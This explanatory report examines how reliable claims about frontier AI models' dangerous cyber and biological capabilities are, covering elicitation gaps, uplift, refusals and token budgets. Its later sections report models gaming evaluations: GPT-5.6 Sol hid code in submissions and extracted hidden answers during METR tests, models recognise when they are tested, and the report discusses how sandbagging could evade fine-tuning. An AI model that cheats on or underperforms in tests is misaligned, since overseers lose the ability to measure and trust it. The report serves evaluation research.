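# How reliable are claims about AI models' dangerous capabilities, and how does red-teaming expertise affect them?

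## What do safety teams claim, and what would make a claim reliable?

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as developing a working attack on a computer system or guiding someone's work on a pathogen. The companies that build the most advanced models test for these capabilities, usually before release, and publish what they find. Government institutes, non-profit groups and hired contractors also run tests. Testers report their results as capability claims, which are statements that a named model can or cannot do something under stated conditions.

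Companies have tied decisions to these claims. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. Lawmakers have since built on these frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires signatories to supply a framework, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

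Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds that come up repeatedly below. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's equivalent labels are High and Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement.

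### Who makes the claims, and how they test

Developers' own safety teams write most of the claims, usually in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists its biology tests separately for the High and Critical thresholds. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models and publishes results under its own name. METR, a non-profit, tests models for several developers. METR, AISI and a group called Frontier Design examined the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Contractors do more specialised testing. Irregular tests hacking ability, and Sequitur Research ran a simulated laboratory exercise whose results appear in OpenAI's card.

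Much of this work is called red teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find out what harm a model could help cause. How much they find depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. Neither measures uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet.

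Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio for uplift:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

If 10% of unaided people finish a task and 30% finish it with the model, U is 3. If nobody finishes it unaided and somebody does with the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a separate warning sign. Reports should give the raw success rates alongside U, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give U = 5. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that red-teaming exercises tend to stop once the model produces harmful text, and that the reports rarely include a comparison with what a motivated person could do using ordinary tools. A red team can therefore show that a model will explain something dangerous without showing whether the explanation helped anyone.

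### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that a model can do something. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network, with no human help, in every run that finished. For such a claim to be reliable, somebody must have checked the success, and the report must describe the conditions exactly. Success was easy to check here because the models had to recover one particular administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

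A rule-out claim, that a model lacks a dangerous capability, needs some reason to think the tests would have found the capability if it were there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes two such claims, that the model does not have CB-2 capabilities and that it remains far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. The main reason given for the CB-2 claim is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. This comparison is sensible, but it carries over any mistake in the judgement of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held only "with some uncertainty".

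Sometimes a developer claims only that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. In July 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry and had activated the matching safeguards. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Treating a model as over a threshold is a weaker claim than finding that it is over, because the developer needs only evidence that its tests can no longer rule the capability out. Poor tests make this claim easier to justify, since they can rule out very little. Outsiders end up in the same position. For example, thezvi doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra deserves the Critical label in biology but is "not so confident" that it doesn't.

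Finally, developers claim that a model is much better at something than earlier ones. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), and the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. That is about 10% more vulnerabilities found, or 44% fewer missed. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled" the discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1 in Mozilla's own scans. All of these figures can be true at once, so a claim of this kind needs the same test, budget and safeguard settings for both models, and a test hard enough that neither scores close to the maximum. It also helps if the models cannot have memorised the answers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an OpenAI test on flaws in the Chrome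 browser and its V8 engine that became public only between June and August 2026, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A claim that a model can do X means that some combination of prompt, tools and budget gets it to do X, so one verified success proves the claim. A claim that it cannot do X is harder to prove because it covers every available combination, including those nobody has tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failure does not set an upper bound, because testers have no principled method for telling whether they have drawn out everything the model can do.

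Repeating the test helps only to a limited extent. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's network, Zero Energy, in all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of doing this. If another model failed all 12 attempts, its true success rate could, by the same standard, still be as high as 22%, and an attacker who can try again for a few hundred dollars might accept those odds. That limit applies only to the prompt, budget and scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and memory) that the testers used, so the 12 failures don't put a limit on the success rate with a better scaffold.

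AISI presented its results as the models' minimum capabilities and said their real capabilities were probably greater. After spending five months building Zero Energy, the institute had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

A success also shows only what a model can do under the test's conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions AISI disclosed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no human or AI defender responded to alarms. One important Windows security feature was off because it worked badly with the simulation. A mistake in the router's set-up also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that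 they therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". The 12 runs prove that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards and with a head start, can take over a small, fairly well-protected network that nobody is watching. That is remarkable, but it doesn't prove that AI can break into any company.

Barnett and Thiergart perhaps go a little far in saying that evaluations give no strong evidence that a capability is absent. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if the model had it. If skilled testers would have found it nine times out of ten, their failure to find it cuts the odds that the model has it to a tenth of what they were. If unskilled testers would have found it one time in five, the odds fall by only a fifth. Nobody knows how likely a given test was to find the capability, and most disputes about claims that a model lacks one stem from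 disagreement about that probability.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out dangerous misuse by people without finding everything a model can do, if they are better than potential attackers at drawing out its dangerous abilities. Developers can give evaluators some of that advantage by providing versions of the model without safety training and letting them train it further on the dangerous task. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the company publishes them. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators could probably outdo amateurs, might not match a state, and were in practice very likely missing things.

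### From a score to a risk

Claiming that a test score shows a danger to the public requires three inferences. The first is from the score to the model's ability, since a more skilled user might get more out of the model. The second is from ability to uplift, which is whether real people, with their limited knowledge and skill, achieve more with the model than without it. The third is from uplift to risk, which depends on whether someone who wants to do harm will get past the safeguards, complete everything the model cannot help with, and defeat the defenders.

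An invented example shows how a claim can hold at one step and fail at the next. Testers ask a model 100 questions about failed laboratory experiments, once each, and it answers 30 correctly. They report that it is weak at laboratory work. A more patient team lets the same model search the literature and check its answers, and it answers 70 correctly, so the first report understated its ability. The second team announces that the model gives beginners as much help as an expert would. But when 20 beginners try the experiment with the model and 20 try it with only the internet, four succeed in each group, so U is 1 and the announcement overstated the uplift. Some critics could therefore cite good evidence that the model is underrated while others cite good evidence that it is overrated.

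Published work on biology shows a similar pattern. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides the path to a biological weapon into stages. At the stage of finding information, measured uplift is large, and models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate them. For the whole path, measured uplift is low, uncertain and does not rise steadily from one model to the next. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and finds a similar split in a single model. The model passed the threshold for expert-level instruction in all four fields, but its uplift varied widely, with the most worrying results in radiological threats and the least in biological ones. An evaluator who tested only the quality of the instruction would have reported the same danger in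 all four fields.

In a more concrete case, Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to work on a demanding research scenario with the model's help. thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said that they could not have finished in the time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved people a great deal of time on plans that graders thought unlikely to work. The time saved is also only an estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues would measure it by comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and the two together on the same task.

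Estimating risk from uplift requires information that no test of the model alone can provide. AISI did not measure how much the two Astra models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but in the same post he warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. Risk also depends on safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names, with strong safeguards in the public version and looser ones in the version for vetted organisations, so the risk presumably differs even though the ability is the same. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such tests, argues that a score for hazardous knowledge overstates risk when the model would refuse to share that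 knowledge, and that a high refusal rate understates risk if the few answers the model does give are good.

Some researchers try to quantify the whole sequence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses benchmark scores to estimate uplift and feeds the estimates into a model of how an attack unfolds. It uses only benchmarks that are unsaturated, accepted by the research community and demonstrably relevant to the risk. Relevance seems the hardest of these to establish, because a difficult, respected benchmark can still test something that no attacker needs.

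### What evaluators would have to declare

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring evaluators to write down steps like these. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, start from the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design safe tasks ("proxy tasks") to stand in for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds. If it fails, developers infer that the model is probably safe to release. For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart say, that inference depends on three assumptions.

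One is that the evaluators have covered the threats, including any route to harm that an attacker might find and they did not. The published frameworks offer little support here. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks, most came out near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. (They scored what the documents promise, and a company may do more than it promises.)

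Another assumption is that the proxy tasks are valid. To rule out a capability, success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, so that a model that fails the first can't do the second. A claim that a model can do something needs a proxy whose success is sufficient, and one test will rarely serve both purposes. In Irregular's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports, the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved and no model managed to attack a fully protected target. But in the same evaluation Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system, so it was still dangerous to easier targets. In biology, testers cannot ethically use the real task. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes passages from OpenAI's card in which Sequitur asked the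 model to modify the DNA of three benign organisms, in simulation. An evaluator would have to justify how well that predicts work on a dangerous organism in a real laboratory.

The remaining assumption is adequate elicitation, and what counts as adequate depends on the threat. Evaluators need to get as much out of the model as an attacker could when the threat is human misuse, but close to the model's true limit when the threat is a model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that evaluators have reached that limit, partly because a model might deliberately underperform on a test, which is known as sandbagging. That worry has become more practical since they wrote. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being evaluated than it had found in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic saw the same tendency in its 5.2 models and acknowledged that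 it makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily underperform on it, but testers can no longer assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require a published list of these assumptions, with a justification for each and review by outside experts, and to halt development where the justification falls short. The halt is contentious because they think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a strict regulator would immediately stop much of AI development. Anyone who thinks the expected harm from today's models is small will find that disproportionate. Regulators could still require disclosure without the halt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that highly consequential release decisions already rely partly on evaluations whose validity is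 difficult to judge, and publishing the assumptions would at least let readers identify which ones to dispute.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as numbered claims. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", has about two pages of argument. The first limitation listed after it is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

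## How far can testing understate what a model can do?

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more skilled or better-funded user could draw out of the same model. Testers create it when they word a prompt badly, leave out a useful tool, stop after a few attempts, cap the computing budget, mark refusals as wrong answers, or skip extra training that would have brought out an ability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) shows how small losses compound in a test with nine such settings. If each setting keeps 95% of the model's performance, 63% is left overall, and if each keeps 90%, 39% is left. The calculation treats the settings as independent, which the paper describes as a simplification, since extra computing, for example, can partly make up for a missing scaffold.

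### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

An early demonstration used models that are now long out of date. In April 2024 Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests for language models. In some tests, a model received the source code of a small C++ program and had to find an input that would crash the program or make it misbehave. No model did well, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models at the time were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

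Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for software vulnerabilities at Google's Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because the model had to reply with a single input. It couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an input that almost worked, and no human researcher works that way. So they built a scaffold called Naptime, which let a model browse the code, run Python scripts, inspect the program in a debugger and submit an input for automatic checking. Each attempt could run to 16 steps. On the "buffer overflow" tests, where the model has to exploit a memory flaw to make a program print a score it should never print, the best result rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

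Some of that rise came from allowing 20 attempts instead of one. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt 20 times, so their buffer overflow scores separate the two changes:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
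| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

With the old prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 over twenty attempts, all of it from partial solutions worth half marks. With the Naptime scaffold, it scored 0.71 in one attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the scaffold, partly because smaller models struggle to chain several tool calls without a mistake. A tester who had tried Naptime only on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have concluded that scaffolds make little difference.

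The prompt also affected the score. Meta's prompt did not tell the model that it needed to exploit a memory flaw, and at first neither did Glazunov and Brand's. When they added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72 over 20 attempts.

On the harder "advanced memory corruption" tests, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but the second figure is too high because models could crash some of the programs in an easy way that Meta had not intended. Once Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, no model scored above 0.58. Meta's set-up had also apparently missed half of GPT-4 Turbo's successes on the original prompt. The model's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects memory errors more consistently, although the tool gave the model no new help.

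Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed to improve substantially before they would affect a security researcher's daily work. Each of their tests contains a flaw that the model can reach by supplying an input, whereas much of real security research consists of working out where to look. Meta's test badly understated how well the models could solve these puzzles, but that does not show that it understated the danger they pose.

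Evaluators can correct for weak prompts and scaffolds by trying several on practice tasks and then running the best one on fresh tasks. If they tune the prompt on the test tasks, the score comes out too high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, commits it to testing with the best available scaffolds and the model's most capable settings. The quality of those scaffolds depends on the testers' skill, and critics accuse developers of putting too little work into them.

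### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 40% over 10 attempts and 92% over 50. A tester who runs the task once will therefore report a failure 19 times out of 20, even though an attacker who tries 50 times would very probably succeed.

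Extra attempts help an attacker only if they can tell which one worked. In much of hacking this is easy, because the program either crashes or doesn't. In biology, someone with 50 laboratory plans, two or three of which would work, still has to find out which ones, and that could take months of lab work. Extra attempts therefore help a hacker much more than they help someone working in biology.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that the chance of success is the same for every task. Naptime's results show how inaccurate its predictions can be when these assumptions don't hold. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 22% of the corrected memory corruption tests in one attempt. If every test had carried the same 22% chance, ten attempts would have solved 92% of them, but ten attempts solved 51%, and 20 solved 58%. The model could evidently solve some tests fairly often and others hardly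 ever. An average success rate of 5% could therefore mean that a model has a 5% chance at every task, so that more attempts would solve more tasks, or that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, so that more attempts wouldn't help. Readers need the results for each task to tell which is true.

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on a model's true success rate after a run of failures. If a model fails all 10 attempts, the highest success rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is about 26%, found by solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05. At that rate, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once 78% of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Testers can run that many attempts with short questions, but doing so is much harder with simulated attacks on a company network.

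### Computing budget

Testers also limit how long each attempt may last, usually by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. For a long time the cap rarely mattered, because models got stuck before they reached it. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post on work with Irregular, reported that this had changed with models released since November 2025. When AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens, it found that about 8% of its tasks could be solved only with more than 10 million. The average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so an attacker could easily afford more tokens than testers had been allowing.

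A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On AISI's trend for leading models in hacking tasks, the horizon at 80% success rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. According to AISI, the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is presumably an extrapolation from the fitted curve and needs some caution. One recent model's horizon rose sixfold, from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, which is well inside the range of the tasks.

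Longer tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that most resemble a serious attack. AISI's simulated network *The Last Ones* would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

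Newer models also make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a low token cap can hide how fast models are improving. For models released over the past year, the improvement trend AISI measures is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI notes, citing METR's results, that gains may not continue on some software tasks either. In biology, a bigger budget will probably help more with computational design, where software can score the result, than with advice about laboratory work, which only an experiment can test.

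Evaluators correct for the token cap by plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a minimum. In AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, success was still rising when the tests stopped at 100 million tokens. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit in the model's ability, although *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a timeout or a cap on the number of turns can also flatten the curve.

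AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or a little over five points per doubling. Each further gain of that size therefore takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. At $10 a run, a 5% success rate comes to $200 per success, which readers can compare with what an attacker might have to spend.

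### Refusals scored as failures

If testers give a model zero for refusing a dangerous question, its score reflects both its ability and its tendency to refuse. SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests, ran into this problem when it tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The filters that normally block biological content were off, but the model still refused some questions because of its training. SecureBio therefore used a refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions a model answered.

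Correcting for refusals can change how models rank. On World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about knowledge only a handful of experts have, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% after correction and refused about 16% of the questions. Counting the refusals as zeros would lower that score to about 53%. The newer GPT-5.5 version scored 53.2% and refused about 5%. The older model was either well ahead or level, depending on how refusals are counted.

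A corrected score assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. Nobody knows whether this is true, since refusals presumably cluster on the most hazardous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. Without that assumption, a model that refuses 35% of the questions and gets 65% of the others right might know anywhere from 42% to 77% of all the answers. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of SecureBio's test on high-concern human pathogens. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the same test, so its very good score on the remainder is almost no evidence of how it would do on the whole test, and SecureBio put a warning sign next to that score.

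Some refusals also contained answers. In ABLE, a test in which models use specialised software to design proteins, GPT-5.5 often declined the task and then carried on with a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original requirements. In one of the nine tasks, every run included a refusal statement, so the correction for refusals removed all the data for that task, even though some of the runs had earned marks. For runs like these, the raw score is a better guide to ability than the corrected one.

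A cleaner solution is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI's framework calls for one, and in June 2026 OpenAI gave METR what it called a "railfree" version of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's experts had to test models that still refused. Three of them spent about 22 hours questioning the two GPT-5.5 versions and struggled to establish how much the models knew, because the models tended to refuse in the areas of virology in which two of the three specialised.

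### Further training

A user who can retrain a model, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of a task), may get more out of it than any prompt would. Testers who use only prompts will miss whatever fine-tuning would have revealed, and they normally can't tell how much they missed because they don't know the full extent of the model's capabilities.

*The Elicitation Game* avoids this problem by hiding abilities in models. The researchers trained language models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Some models had a standard password lock, and others had a new, more robust one based on circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing.

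For multiple-choice questions, well-chosen prompts recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal values while it runs, did not. For writing code, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the models with the more robust lock. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the necessary access.

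A careful tester who relied on prompts would therefore have wrongly concluded that one of these models could not write the code. This doesn't show how often the same mistake happens with ordinary models, because the researchers built the locks to resist prompting. An ability that a model just happens not to show may be much easier to bring out.

Fine-tuning can also lead testers to overstate what a model could do, by teaching it something new. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the year 2024 in its prompt. Developers could probably train even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to do that, so they couldn't infer anything from success about what the model could do before the training. Testers can train on one set of tasks and test on another, but if the two differ too much, the training may not bring out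 the hidden ability. Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it matters less when a company publishes a model's weights, because attackers can then fine-tune the model themselves. OpenAI's framework accordingly gives the release of weights as a case where tests should include fine-tuning.

### When a test can set an upper limit

OpenAI's framework describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees that tests give a lower bound, but objects that their purpose is to find an upper one. The objection is fair, because a developer who releases a model without extra safeguards after it fails dangerous-capability tests is treating the results as an upper bound.

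Like Barnett and Thiergart, Redwood Research thinks testers can sometimes establish an upper limit on what people could do by misusing a model. It proposes comparing the red team's labour and skill with those of the people who might misuse the model. A red team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to do something, the terrorists probably can't either. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, the terrorists can use it, but the red team can also use it to run its tests again.

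The comparison no longer works once outsiders have the weights, because no red team can match everyone who might work on a copy. It also requires tasks that are hard enough for the model to fail. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set, even with the 2.5-million-token cap, so AISI could not tell at what length they would start to fail.

A ceiling on misuse therefore applies to a particular kind of attacker for a limited time, such as lone amateurs using this year's methods. In its framework, OpenAI promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests as needed. The framework may soon change, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it.

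### When the model distorts the test

Comparing the red team with likely attackers doesn't help if the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), because it might do things in use that it never did for the red team, however skilled the team was.

Redwood Research lists three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it cannot work out how to sandbag when asked, its scores follow the trend from earlier models, and it does well on easy problems and badly on hard ones in the usual pattern. The first kind becomes harder to obtain as models improve. Redwood Research judged the models of its day to be barely at the edge of the reasoning required, and models have improved a great deal since. The other two kinds depend on knowing what score to expect. They would help testers detect a sudden drop in coding ability, which has years of past results, but not in an unusual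 skill that nobody has measured before.

Fine-tuning should in principle remove sandbagging, because the training penalises poor performance. But it could fail in a case Redwood Research describes, where a developer with ten dangerous tasks trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the second group, the training never penalises the underperformance. Training on human demonstrations can also fall short, because a model's best method may not be a human one. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to imitate the humans might have done worse.

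Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by making a conservative upper estimate from the results in which the model did not sandbag. The second option requires them to know which results those are.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their latest models can recognize when they are being tested, which is harder to correct for. A model that recognizes a test might hold back, try harder than usual or refuse more often, so testers know that its score may be wrong but not whether it is too high or too low.

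Cheating, unlike sandbagging, has already spoiled a major measurement. METR (2026) tried in June to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, this time at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

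| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

GPT-5.6 Sol comes out roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counts as failure, which is the usual rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, the model can handle tasks that take a human nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The usual rule may understate ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success overstates ability wherever real work offers no such shortcut. Excluding the runs with cheating avoids both errors but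 removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the resulting estimate has an enormous uncertainty interval. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement about what the model can be expected to do, and METR's own test contributed very little to it.

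Cheating is mostly noise when the claim is about software engineering, but when the claim is about hacking, a model that breaks into the test environment to read the answers has shown some of the skill in question. Glazunov and Brand had to decide whether to count a milder case, in which their models crashed programs by an unintended route. They removed the route and ran the tests again.

Testers can reduce cheating by fixing the bugs and wording the instructions more carefully, since METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact task instructions both affect how often models cheat. They can also read the transcripts of the runs, which AISI argued for in an October 2025 post listed on its *Science of Evaluations* page. These steps address only the cheating that testers detect. If the next model appears to cheat less, it may be cheating less or hiding it better. METR says testers can't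 tell which from a conventional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Tests of older and weaker models

A test can also understate what AI can do if it uses a model weaker than the best one available. Developers' safety teams mostly avoid this problem because they test the model they are about to release, but academic researchers often test weaker models. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large index of publications from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They compared the models in each paper with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

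The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Tested models have been falling further behind by about 4 points a year. Just over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general when the researchers had tested particular models, so a newspaper or regulator can mistake a result about a cheap model with no tools for a result about what AI is unable to do.

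The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers don't say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. In the 746 papers that do give a date and whose models have a score on the index, the median gap is only 3.52 points. The median may be lower there because the estimated dates for other papers are too late, which would make their models look more outdated than they were, or because researchers careful enough to give the date also choose better models. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any of the tests with stronger models, so they can't say how many of the negative findings would be overturned, though some surely wouldn't be.

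Readers also can't easily make the adjustment themselves. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor read in full give the date of the tests, and only 21.2% of those on models with an optional reasoning mode say whether it was on.

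## Do developers' published reports support their conclusions?

Outsiders usually can't rerun a developer's tests, because they lack the unreleased model, the private questions or the computing budget, so they have to judge a rule-out claim from the developer's published report. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that the reports of the time were not good enough for this. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety. He wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results in which their models often seemed to do well, stated that the models were not too dangerous, and usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. He also thought that the companies did a poor job of eliciting their models' capabilities and disclosed too little for outsiders to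 tell how poor.

When he launched a second website to analyse these reports, he wrote in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that he knew of almost no other analysis like it.

### Two examples from 2025

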